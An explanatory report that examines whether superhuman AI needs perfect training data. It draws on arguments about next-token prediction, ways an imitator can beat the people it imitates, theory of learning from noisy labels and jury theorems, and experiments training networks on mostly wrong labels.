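# Does superhuman AI require perfect training data? The argument, the evidence and what follows for large language models

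## The claim, its terms and its premises

The claim that superhuman AI requires perfect training data rests on the premise that a program that learns from examples can do no better than those examples. If so, a program could outperform every human at a task only if its examples contained no mistakes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn from text that people wrote, and people make mistakes. If the argument is sound, these models may match human experts across a wide range of work but will not surpass them in most of it.

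Much of the argument's appeal comes from a comparison with the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with random moves, played against itself and received a score of +1 or −1 at the end of each game. It became stronger than any human player. Its score came from the rules of Go, which leave no doubt about who has won. A language model, by contrast, learns from web pages, where a correct answer to a chemistry question may appear next to a confident wrong one, with nothing to show which is correct.

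### How a language model learns

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a language model in stages. They first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. In the next stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. An algorithm compares this forecast with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make that token a little more probable. Pretraining runs over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

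Suppose a page in the training data reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Pretraining makes "Sydney" more probable after "The capital of Australia is", just as it would have made "Canberra" more probable if the page had said that instead. The training signal, meaning whatever measures how well the learner did, is here the text somebody wrote, whether or not it is true.

Pretraining yields a base model, which developers refine in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on a narrower set of examples, such as well-written answers to typical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and developers reward good ones and penalize bad ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is based on which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a verifier, a procedure that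 checks whether an output is correct, such as an answer key for a mathematics problem or a set of tests for code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described RLVR as the new major stage of training that emerged in 2025.

Mistakes can enter at every stage of training. In pretraining they come from the people who wrote the web text, in fine-tuning from whoever wrote the examples, and in human feedback from the raters. In RLVR the training signal is wrong only where the verifier is wrong. "Trained on flawed human text" therefore describes pretraining well but RLVR rather badly, and the argument has to deal with both.

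### Superhuman compared with whom?

"Superhuman" can mean better than a typical expert, the best individual, a group of experts working together, or anything humanity as a whole could manage. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses a standard near the top of this range. It reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large collectives of experts on virtually all tasks. The comparison is with the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve if it could recruit from the entire human population. The report gives the example of tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The date matters because people perform better with better tools, so the human benchmark would otherwise keep rising. The report also counts AlphaGo, the predecessor of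 AlphaGo Zero, as superhuman, but only in a single domain.

Morris and colleagues proposed a finer scale in 2024, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises. Competent systems reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults, expert systems the 90th and virtuoso systems the 99th; superhuman systems exceed all humans. Even well-known programs do not always get the same label. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the scale that classes AlphaGo as virtuoso rather than superhuman.

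A system can also be superhuman most of the time but sometimes fail badly. Researchers have found tactics that beat strong Go programs, and human players can copy them. David Wu, who first developed the Go program KataGo, now calls such programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", according to Scientific American.

In this report, "superhuman" without a qualifier means better at a stated task than the best individual human. This is the natural benchmark for the argument about training data. A lower bar would make the argument too easy to defeat, because a model that copied only the best surgeons' decisions would beat the typical surgeon without exceeding its source. Breadth is also a poor test, because a model that matched the leading specialist in each of fifty fields would know more than any person alive without surpassing the people it learned from in any field.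 Both cases are consistent with the argument. A higher bar, such as outperforming all of humanity, would make the argument too hard to defeat, because a model could break the supposed ceiling without doing that.

### Perfect in what respect?

"Perfect data" is just as loose a term. Strictly, it means examples whose answers are all correct. Consistency, coverage and correct feedback are separate properties, and a training set can have one without the others.

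A program could learn multiplication from a list of products. If the list has no mistakes, it is perfect in the strict sense, even if it stops at 12 × 12 and so lacks coverage. If it always gives 7 × 8 as 54, it is consistent but wrong. A list that gives 56 on most lines and 54 or 58 on a few is mostly right, though inconsistent. The program could also learn without a list, by guessing products and having a calculator mark each guess. It would then have correct feedback but no correct examples to start from, which was roughly AlphaGo Zero's position.

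Whether an example is correct also depends on what it is checked against. The argument concerns accuracy about the world, and web text contains a great many errors about the world, even though it contains few as a record of what people wrote.

Karpathy has used the phrase "perfect training set" in another sense. In a 2024 remark that Willison also quotes, he described a process in which each model helps rewrite the training data for the next, until the data is so good that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would become strong by current standards if trained on it. Karpathy complains that ordinary web text mixes demonstrations of thinking with facts to memorise, so his ideal concerns the form of the data at least as much as its correctness.

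### The argument in three premises

No author seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. It is reconstructed here from the views of several writers who each accept parts of it, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

1. A learned system cannot exceed the accuracy of what it learns from.
2. The systems that became superhuman had an error-free source to learn from.
3. Language models have no such source for most tasks.

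Therefore, language models will not become superhuman at those tasks.

"Source" here has to cover feedback as well as examples, or AlphaGo Zero, which had no human examples, would fall outside premise 2. The conclusion leaves open what language models may do at any task that has an exact source.

Premise 1, the idea of a ceiling, is the most widespread of the three. University lecture notes titled *AlphaGo* state that a network that learns to copy expert moves "can only be as good as the humans it imitates". Silver and colleagues wrote more cautiously that even reliable expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it. In a column for the newspaper Les Echos, Gaël Varoquaux argues that chatbots and image recognition systems also learn by imitation and therefore cannot easily surpass their creators. Connor Blake, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that because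 people make mistakes and understand the world incompletely, it seems "highly unlikely" that a model trained on their words could produce new concepts in mathematics or science.

Others question whether the ceiling exists, or deny it. *Transcendence*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, grants that one may not expect a model to outperform the people whose data it imitates, then examines whether it can. In a LessWrong discussion, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?*, one participant notes that people often assert such a bound for future GPT models and calls the claim technically false. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* replies that a student can learn a teacher's methods and then do better with them.

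In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Leandro von Werra ties the ceiling to the history of language models, writing that "If we had superhuman data, we would train superhuman models by now". Von Werra argues that models do well at tasks where developers have given them plenty of good data and are fragile elsewhere. On this account, they became good at programming because the public record is rich, with 28 million public repositories a year, containing more than a billion commits (saved changes) and the discussions around them. They became good at mathematics once developers had gathered many high-quality exercises and proofs. They lag in science because the failed experiments and arguments behind a published paper rarely reach the web, which supports premise 3. However, von Werra's "superhuman data" can contain errors, and it can include material that a model generated and a test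 suite filtered.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the clearest version of premise 2 in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, late 2023). Lee argues that chess has misled people because it is "a game of perfect information and simple, deterministic rules". Under such rules, better algorithms and more computing power can always make a program stronger. Translating a document, inventing a technology or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge, and a general cannot calculate a battle in advance the way a chess engine calculates an exchange of pieces. Varoquaux makes a similar argument about feedback, saying that progress in Go and mathematics was possible because it is easy to verify whether the program has "won".

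Lee's reasoning differs from the reconstructed argument because it relies on gaps in the training data rather than errors. Lee imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks and asks whether 200 would make her superhuman. They would not, because the other 180 contain little that she does not already know. She would still lack the knowledge to go further even if every textbook were flawless. Lee therefore expects AI to level off near human performance on many tasks, but considers it entirely possible that AI will eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive work.

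The most similar prominent argument comes from Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading figures in reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that imitating humans "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important tasks. They suggest that an agent that had learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits. They also see human feedback as a limit, because if experts rate a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent cannot discover a better strategy that the experts fail to appreciate. So far they agree with premise 1. They disagree with premise 3 because they think the world offers plenty of signals to learn from, such as costs, exam results, energy consumption and crop yields. They expect agents that learn from such signals to become superhuman.

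### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result. The argument holds only if perfect data is necessary for superhuman AI. Von Werra's sentence, taken by itself, implies that superhuman data is sufficient for superhuman models, but it does not exclude other ways of producing them. Lee's student shows that flawless data can be insufficient, which leaves open whether it is necessary.

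Premise 2 can also be read in two ways. It could mean only that past superhuman systems had exact sources. That could be true of a handful of board games simply because researchers started with the problems that were easiest to score. To support the conclusion, the premise has to mean that these systems could not have become superhuman with less exact sources.

Premise 1 requires only a source more accurate than the best human. Suppose the best radiologist reads 95 per cent of scans correctly, and later biopsies give a hospital labels that are 99 per cent correct. A system trained on those labels could reach 99 per cent and beat the radiologist without violating premise 1. The requirement that the source be error-free comes entirely from premise 2.

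A weaker version of the argument requires only that the signal be persistently accurate. It may contain mistakes, but it must keep favouring better answers over worse ones throughout training, including answers better than any human would give. Exam results are a noisy measure of what a student has learned, but they meet this requirement as long as students who know more tend to score higher. A rater who marks down advanced proofs they cannot follow fails the requirement for those proofs, however reliably they judge easier ones. Silver and Sutton are much closer to this version than to the strict one. Under this version, premise 3 must establish that language models lack even a noisy signal of this kind for most tasks. This is harder to show, because rough measures of success are far more common than exact ones.

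### What would refute each premise

An experiment would refute premise 1 if a model trained only on the outputs of some source scored higher than that source on the same test, with both marked against an independent answer key. If several people or programs supplied the data, the model must be compared with the best of them, since beating only their average is weaker evidence. The model must also have had no other way to learn the answers, such as earlier training on better text.

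One superhuman system whose source contained known errors would disprove premise 2, though it would not show that language models can also become superhuman from a flawed source. The place to look for one is outside board games. Genewein and colleagues name AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, alongside AlphaGo as superhuman in a single domain, and AlphaFold's predictions cannot be scored by a set of rules, as a game of Go can.

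Premise 3 is about most tasks, so a few counterexamples will not refute it. Refuting it would require verifiers for a large share of the work that people care about or, for the weaker version, measurements good enough to train on. Whether the premise holds can also change over time, and Lee was writing about two years before RLVR became a major stage of training.

The conclusion can also be tested directly. If a language model became superhuman at a task for which it had no exact source, something in the argument would have to be wrong, though the result alone would not show which premise was false. A model that outdid every mathematician at writing proofs for a proof checker would not be a counterexample, because the proof checker is an exact source.

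## Does predicting human text limit a model to human ability?

Examining what pretraining rewards is one way to test premise 1, that a learned system cannot exceed the accuracy of what it learns from. At each token, the model's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Pretraining lowers the average of these penalties, which is called the next-token loss.

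People who disagree about whether predicting human text limits a model to human ability generally accept this description. Some infer that a model with the lowest possible loss would write as well as people do and no better. Others reply that predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it.

### The case for a limit

Suppose that 70 per cent of the web pages containing "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30 per cent with "Sydney", and that nothing earlier on the page indicates which word comes next. A model that gives the two words those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives "Canberra" 99 per cent and "Sydney" 1 per cent is closer to the truth about Australia, but its loss is 1.39. In general, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so an ideal predictor reproduces the distribution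 of its training text, including its mistakes.

If human text contains no superhuman work, a model that reproduces its distribution perfectly will produce none either. Making the model larger or training it longer brings its output closer to that distribution, but not beyond it. This could even remove an ability. If a model had extended some pattern of good reasoning further than people do, a better fit to human text would undo the extension. Similarly, children learning English often say "goed" because they have extended a rule too far, and they stop once they learn the exception.

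Asking for a superhuman answer also does not help much. Even if a model had worked out what causes Alzheimer's disease, the best prediction of what follows "The cause of Alzheimer's disease is" would still be "not fully understood", because that is how such sentences usually end. A prompt made to look like a medical textbook from 2050 has a similar problem, since web pages that open like that today are mostly fiction or speculation. Fine-tuning on questions and answers changes whose text the model predicts, but the people who wrote the answers do not know the cause either.

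A strong model may also portray someone weaker than itself. It could imitate a person of average intelligence more faithfully than any novelist or actor, which would be a superhuman skill, but the character would still fail the mathematics problems that an average person fails.

This argument still allows a model to surpass people in some ways. Encyclopedia articles and scientific papers often take a group of authors weeks to draft and correct, and a model that predicts such text well can produce something similar in a single pass. It might also do slightly better than the best authors in the data by working as they do but making fewer mistakes. Kinds of ideas that no author has had are much harder to extrapolate, because the data contains no examples of them.

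### Text as a record of the world

The main reply is that people are only one of the causes of what they write. Cleo Nardo, in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, suggests thinking of internet text as "written by the entire universe", with humans doing the typing. Nardo's example is chess games between copies of Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any person. A human may have posted the games, but a model would have to learn chess at Stockfish's level to predict the moves well. A commenter on the post gives two more examples, the results sections of scientific papers and records of stock prices.

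The Stockfish games show that web text contains some superhuman output, which weakens one step in the case for a limit. But they leave premise 1 intact, because a model that learned from Stockfish would only match its source. The results section is a stronger challenge to that premise. The scientists ran the experiment because they could not predict its outcome, so a model that could predict it would understand something they did not.

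Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model may need to be more intelligent than whoever produced the text it predicts. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Anyone can write such a list by choosing two primes, such as 7,907 and 7,919, and multiplying them. A model that has seen only the product, 62,615,533, has to factor it to predict what comes next. With large enough primes, this becomes practically impossible, though writing the list remains easy.

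Yudkowsky argues that the same holds for mistakes. Making an error takes no special skill, but foreseeing exactly which error a person will make requires knowing that person very well. He compares the model to an actress who reproduces her character's errors without being equally error-prone herself. This is the distinction in the title, since an imitator only has to produce something a person might have written, while a predictor has to anticipate what a particular person did write.

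Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected in a reply to the post that this would rarely be worthwhile for a system with limited resources. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the same faulty process that produced it, so the predictor in effect learns the error. Random errors are essentially unpredictable. Kulveit still agreed with Yudkowsky that the difficulty of the prediction task is not capped at human level.

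*If Anyone Builds It* gives a historical version of the argument. In the late 1500s, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler later used these records to discover that planets move in ellipses, which Brahe never worked out. A model trained on texts from before 1601 would have to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. Its loss would fall as it got better at locating Mars, including on nights when the planet appears to move backwards across the sky. Training would therefore strengthen whatever parts of the model captured the planet's motion, whether or not Brahe understood that motion. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter AGI Friday, uses a similar medical example, in which doctors write up cases of a new disease they do not understand and a model has to predict the next symptom.

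The example shows that the loss would reward an understanding of planetary motion, but not that a model would acquire one. For centuries, astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy predicted the backward motion of Mars using circles that moved on other circles. Their scheme fitted the sky fairly well but was wrong about how planets move, and a model could learn something similar. If Anyone Builds It acknowledges this in a note that mentions studies in which language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

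Even so, "what it learns from" in premise 1 is ambiguous. In Brahe's case, it could mean the journal or the man who kept it. A model that learned planetary motion from the journal would have gone beyond Brahe's understanding without contradicting any accurate entry in it. The argument about flawed human text depends on the second meaning, because the model's limit is supposed to follow from the limits of the people who wrote the text. That inference fails for text that records events, because the quality of a record depends on how carefully people observed and copied things down, and they can do that well for things they cannot explain. The premise is more plausible for text that consists of opinions and reasoning, since there may be no independent record behind the words.

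### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

The examples so far concern facts about the world that happen to be recorded in text. Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, asks whether a model could also do better than people if it learns only to predict their answers to questions. Cunningham finds five ways this could happen, which differ in how far beyond human ability they would take a model.

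The simplest way for a model to exceed the people it learned from is to remove the noise in their answers. Suppose three people estimate a distance of 100 kilometres as 90, 101 and 115. Their average, 102, is wrong by 2 kilometres, while the average person is wrong by almost 9. One of the three came closer than the average, but if a different person comes closest each time, the average can beat every individual over many questions. An ideal predictor gives each answer as often as people do, and a model that only reproduces the mixture of several people's answers to the same questions provably cannot beat the best of them. The gain therefore depends on taking the model's average or most probable answer.

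Specialisation works because people tend to write about what they know. Cunningham notes that a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. If a children's radiologist labels scans of children and a veterinary radiologist labels scans of animals, a model trained on both sets could beat either of them over the whole collection. It need not beat either one in their own field, so this route mostly produces breadth, which is compatible with a ceiling at human ability in each field. It also fails where the people who write most about a subject are the least accurate, as when a model asked about the traits of Virgos answers like an astrologer.

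A model can also interpolate, combining facts that no single person has in full. A machine with two switches illustrates Cunningham's algebra for this. One engineer measures an output of 8 with both switches on and 4 with only the first switch off. Another also measures 8 with both on, but 6 with only the second switch off. If the effects of the switches add up, turning off the first lowers the output by 4 and turning off the second lowers it by 2, so the output with both off must be 2. A model trained on both sets of measurements has enough information to work this out, although neither engineer does. A practical case would be translation between two languages when no living person speaks both, although Cunningham had not found a confirmed example.

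A model may also have an advantage over people because its priors differ from theirs. A prior is what a learner expects before seeing the data, such as whether a smooth curve is more likely than a repeating cycle. Two learners with different priors will extend the same observations differently. If astronomers had recorded a cycle without noticing it, a model whose prior favored cycles might continue the record better than they could. Researchers have known since the 1950s that simple linear regressions can outperform clinical experts who judge from a few measurements. Cunningham could not give a clear example of a language model outperforming people in this way.

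The last route uses tacit knowledge, which people apply without being able to state it. Someone may recognise a good summary at once but struggle to write one. If a model learns to predict such judgements, a program can search for the summary that scores highest. Cunningham cites a study by Stiennon and colleagues in which people preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time, but warns that the human writers may not have been aiming for the standard the raters applied. The method is also not pure imitation, because it learns from ratings as well as text.

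According to Cunningham, removing noise and combining specialists' knowledge can be enough for a model to make fewer errors overall than the best individual. A harder standard is to compare the model on each question with the person who answers that question best. Those two mechanisms will not normally be enough to meet this standard, so a model would need one of the other three.

A model that imitates human text has less information than the writers if they record only part of what they have observed. If they also write freely about subjects they do not understand, their guesses dilute what the experts wrote. Cunningham called the evidence for superhuman performance unclear, partly because many tests treat human labels as the correct answers. If the labellers mistake a dog for a wolf, a model that correctly identifies the dog is marked wrong.

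### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute arises because "ability" can mean what good prediction would require, what a given model can do, or what the model shows in response to a prompt. The case against a limit is mainly about the first meaning and the case for one is mainly about the third, so both can be right about the same ideal predictor. It would predict the next entries in Brahe's journal better than Brahe could have, but it would still complete the sentence about Alzheimer's disease with "not fully understood".

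There is little disagreement about the ability required. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* summarizes the claim as saying that the objective does not stop rewarding greater capability at human level, and even Kulveit, who thought Yudkowsky's reasoning faulty, accepted that. Defenders of a limit can accept it too. They can also grant that a large body of text implies more than any of its writers knew, but doubt that a model will infer it or that anyone will extract it from the model. They can add that text often fits many explanations equally well. Scientists run experiments to choose between such explanations, but a model that only reads cannot, so even an ideal predictor would sometimes have to divide its probability among them.

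The ability a model shows depends heavily on the prompt. Cunningham illustrates this with the question "Where will Venus be on June the 16th?" and the opening of a record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". If the model had found a pattern that astronomers had missed, it should answer the question as an astronomer would, with the astronomer's mistake, but complete the record with the true position. By the same logic, a researcher would draw out an unknown fact about Alzheimer's disease by having the model fill in the results of a trial. This method overcomes the objection that nobody has written the superhuman answer down, but only if the answer can take the form of an observation, which proofs, plans and designs usually cannot.

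In chess, there is no such record to complete. A commenter called titotal, replying to Yudkowsky, imagined a future GPT model trained on every human chess game but no computer games. titotal argued that the model would mostly be predicting how a champion such as Magnus Carlsen would play, and that Stockfish would easily beat it. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, answered that many game records give the result before the moves, so someone could state in the prompt that White wins and get better play than the average game contains.

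The prompt would help, but a calculation suggests that the gain per move is small. Suppose that in some position players choose a routine move 80 per cent of the time and win half of those games, and choose a stronger move 20 per cent of the time and win 80 per cent of those. The stronger move then appears in 29 per cent of the games they win, so an ideal predictor given the result would raise its probability from 20 to 29 per cent. Such gains add up over a whole game, but they favour good moves that people sometimes find, and the prompt would not make a move that no human would play any more likely. Titotal's doubt therefore seems well founded for a model that learns only from human games, at least if this prompt is its only help.

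Neither argument settles what ability a model actually has. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton said that language models can predict what a person would say but "don't have the ability to predict what will happen". Patel disagreed, arguing that nobody could emulate trillions of tokens of internet text without building a model of the world. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), argues that the training objective reveals little about what goes on inside a model. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but they do not think about reproduction when they do algebra. Alexander cites research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks. Claude tracks its place in the line with spiral-shaped patterns in a six-dimensional space, a method it can hardly have copied from the people who wrote the text. The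 finding supports Alexander's point about methods, but predicting line breaks is a modest task, and the finding does not show how much a model understands about medicine or physics.

In another reply to Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of how much a model's useful ability comes from copying human reasoning. The model first predicts directly how a news story will end, then predicts the ending again by writing out a person's step-by-step reasoning about it. If the second forecast is better, a good part of the model's useful ability comes from copying the steps that people take. In 2023, Christiano thought that each approach was better in some respects and that copying human steps was more useful for most economically valuable work. A model that relies on copied reasoning is more exposed to errors in that reasoning, so it is more limited by the quality of the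 text. Christiano also expected the copying to become unnecessary as prediction approached perfection.

No real model is close to that point, and the difficulty of a task is a poor guide to the skill of whoever attempts it. Christiano's example is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent's move is visible in advance but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a program that wins a third of its games is unimpressive because random play does as well. Those who argue against a limit make similar concessions. Nardo claims only that human authorship of the text does not rule out a GPT model learning superhuman chess, not that such a model can learn it. Yudkowsky expects that no GPT model will factor large numbers, and If Anyone Builds It grants that current models are "not quite there yet".

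The argument over ideal predictors also applies less to current practice than it once did. A later commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question of a model trained only to predict human text "academic in 2024", since developers by then also used human feedback and synthetic data. Reinforcement learning has since made the argument even less applicable, because it rewards outputs for something other than resembling human text.

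## Random errors: what a learner can recover from wrong examples

The simplest way a model might outdo the people it learns from is by removing the noise from their answers, and theorists worked out the limits of this long before language models existed. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, use the case of a customs officer learning to recognize smugglers on sight. During training, the officer searches every traveller, and each search yields one example, which pairs the traveller's appearance and behaviour with the label "smuggler" or "not a smuggler". Some labels are wrong, because a search can miss a hidden stash or turn up contraband planted in an innocent person's bag. Angluin and Laird assume that each label is wrong with some probability h, independently of the others.

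Suppose that appearance perfectly predicts who is a smuggler, so that everyone who looks a certain way is one. If h is 10 per cent, about nine in ten of these travellers receive the right label, and if h is 30 per cent, about seven in ten do. As long as h is below one half, the right label is the more common one for every kind of traveller, and an officer who has searched enough people can find it by counting. If h is one half, the labels are random and the officer can learn nothing from them, however many there are.

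### How much data the noise costs

When some labels are wrong, there may be no rule that fits every example, so the learner looks for the rule that disagrees with the fewest. The true rule disagrees only with the wrong labels, which occur at rate h. A rule that misclassifies a fraction e of travellers disagrees with the correct labels inside that fraction and the wrong labels outside it, so its rate of disagreement is e(1 − h) + (1 − e)h, which equals h + e(1 − 2h). This is more than h whenever h is below one half, so in the long run the true rule has the fewest disagreements. With 30 per cent noise, the true rule disagrees with 30 per cent of the labels, and a rule that misclassifies a tenth of travellers disagrees with 34 per cent.

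Without noise, the two rates would have been 0 and 10 per cent. Noise narrows the gap from e to e(1 − 2h), and a narrower gap takes more data to detect. Chance fluctuations in an observed rate shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so halving them takes four times as many examples. The number of examples needed therefore grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2h)².

| Share of labels flipped (h) | 1 − 2h | Factor 1/(1 − 2h)² | Examples needed in place of 1,000 clean ones |
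|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | about 1.6 | about 1,600 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 | 6,250 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 | 2.5 million |
| 50% | 0 | unbounded | no number is enough |

No learning method can avoid this need for more examples. In *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, Gentile and Helmbold (1998) proved a lower bound that depends on h in the same way, and it holds even if the method is designed with advance knowledge of how the noise works. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) use the same factor to motivate a scaling law for language models, counting D noisy examples as D(1 − 2h)² clean ones.

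Random label errors increase the number of examples a learner needs, but they do not limit how accurate it can become. With enough examples, a training set in which 30 per cent of the labels are wrong can yield a rule that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025), many learning algorithms can reach any accuracy short of perfection under random label noise. If an adversary chooses how to corrupt the examples, however, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is roughly the share of examples corrupted.

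Even with enough data, a computer may not be able to find the rule in a reasonable time. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be intractable even for very simple kinds of rule. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, found a way round this for most of the cases theorists had studied. An algorithm that relies only on statistics of large samples, such as how often nervous travellers are smugglers, can tolerate any noise rate below one half. The notable exception is parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of certain switches are on. If the switches are set at random, no single switch is correlated with the answer, so there are no useful partial statistics to collect.

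Noise can also be uneven. Angluin and Laird give an example that, applied to the customs officer, involves two kinds of traveller, all of them smugglers. The first kind makes up a tenth of travellers and is mislabelled 60 per cent of the time. The second makes up the rest and is mislabelled 48 per cent of the time. Overall, 49.2 per cent of labels are wrong, still less than half. But the false rule that only the second kind are smugglers disagrees with 47.2 per cent of the labels, fewer than the true rule does, and more data only makes the mistake more certain. For counting to work, the right answer has to be the most common label for each kind of case, not just on average across all cases.

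### Majority votes

Voting applies the same reasoning to a single question. The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic theorem in 1785, and *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) reviews it and its later refinements. Suppose 101 voters answer a yes/no question independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. On average 60.6 of them are right, with a standard deviation of about five. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. With three such voters the majority would be right 65 per cent of the time, and with eleven, 75 per cent.

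Adding voters doesn't help if they copy each other. If 100 of them repeat whatever the first one says, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, like a single voter. Votes can also be correlated without copying, because voters may tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose each voter is right 75 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 45 per cent of the time on the other half, which still makes 60 per cent overall. A majority of 101 is then right about 58 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a single voter. As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy falls towards 50 per cent, because it gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong. In general, a very large vote gets a question right if and only if voters are more likely to give the right answer than any other.

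Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real juries seldom meet Condorcet's condition, which requires that jurors' votes have no common cause except the fact of guilt or innocence. In court, jurors all see the same evidence, and if it points to the wrong person, adding jurors does not help. Dietrich and Spiekermann also see a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. Medical training is a plausible example, since doctors who learned from the same textbook got both their skill and some of their mistakes from it.

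### Neural networks trained on mostly wrong labels

These theorems do not imply that a neural network trained in the ordinary way will behave like a careful counter of votes. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested whether it does in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), using three standard collections of pictures. For each correctly labelled picture, they added a number of pictures with labels chosen at random. They measured accuracy on separate test pictures with correct labels.

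Researchers added up to 100 random labels for each correct one in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A random label is right by luck one time in ten, so at the maximum, an average of 11 labels in every 101 were correct, and each of the nine wrong digits had 10. A four-layer network trained on these labels still classified 91 per cent of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs of ten kinds of object, a larger network reached 85 per cent accuracy with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, a much harder collection, a network trained with five random labels per correct one had the right answer among its top five guesses 70 per cent of the time.

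In the MNIST test, a model trained on labels that were right 11 per cent of the time was right 91 per cent of the time, measured against an independent answer key. This refutes premise 1 as a general statement about learned systems. The result is not superhuman, since people read digits more accurately than that, and Rolnick and colleagues note that clean labels always did better than the same quantity of noisy ones. Here too the gain depends on taking the most probable answer, since a network that gave each digit as often as the labels do would be right only 11 per cent of the time. In a language model, the temperature setting controls how strongly the most probable output is favoured, and lower values favour it more.

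The amount of data needed grew about as much as the theory would suggest. A network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST when there were ten random labels per correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. Counting the random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000, or about 23-fold. The right digit's lead over each wrong one shrank from 1/11 to 1/51 of the labels. If the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of that lead, as in the yes/no case, it should increase about 21-fold.

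A network adjusts its weights after each batch of examples. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that it can learn despite random labels because the adjustments from those labels roughly cancel within a batch, while those from correct labels add up. They also tried skewing the wrong labels towards particular digits. Accuracy held up until the favoured wrong digit was almost as common as the right one.

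Their wrong labels could depend on the digit but never on the individual picture, whereas human mistakes depend on the picture too. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared random errors with human annotators' errors on CIFAR pictures. At the same error rate, the human errors did more harm, because people mislabel the ambiguous and misleading pictures, which gives the network a pattern to learn. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites a similar result for step-by-step reasoning, from a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer. Language models tolerated many isolated slips in their training examples, such as a single miscalculation, but even a few logical errors that spoiled every later step hurt their performance.

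### When a network memorizes the errors

A large network can also fit wrong labels by storing them one at a time. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. Their network reproduced every training label but scored about 10 per cent on new pictures, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95 per cent of about a million random labels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and their error on new pictures rose steadily with the proportion of random labels.

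These results look worse than those of Rolnick and colleagues partly because Zhang and colleagues overwrote correct labels, so adding noise left fewer right examples to learn from. Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of right examples fixed. They also reused the same pictures under many conflicting labels, which no network can memorize all at once, but they got nearly identical results when they gave each wrong label its own picture.

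Training time also matters. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share and only later memorize the exceptions. Stopping training early can therefore let a network learn the patterns without memorizing many of the errors. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, could also make memorization harder without hurting performance on real data.

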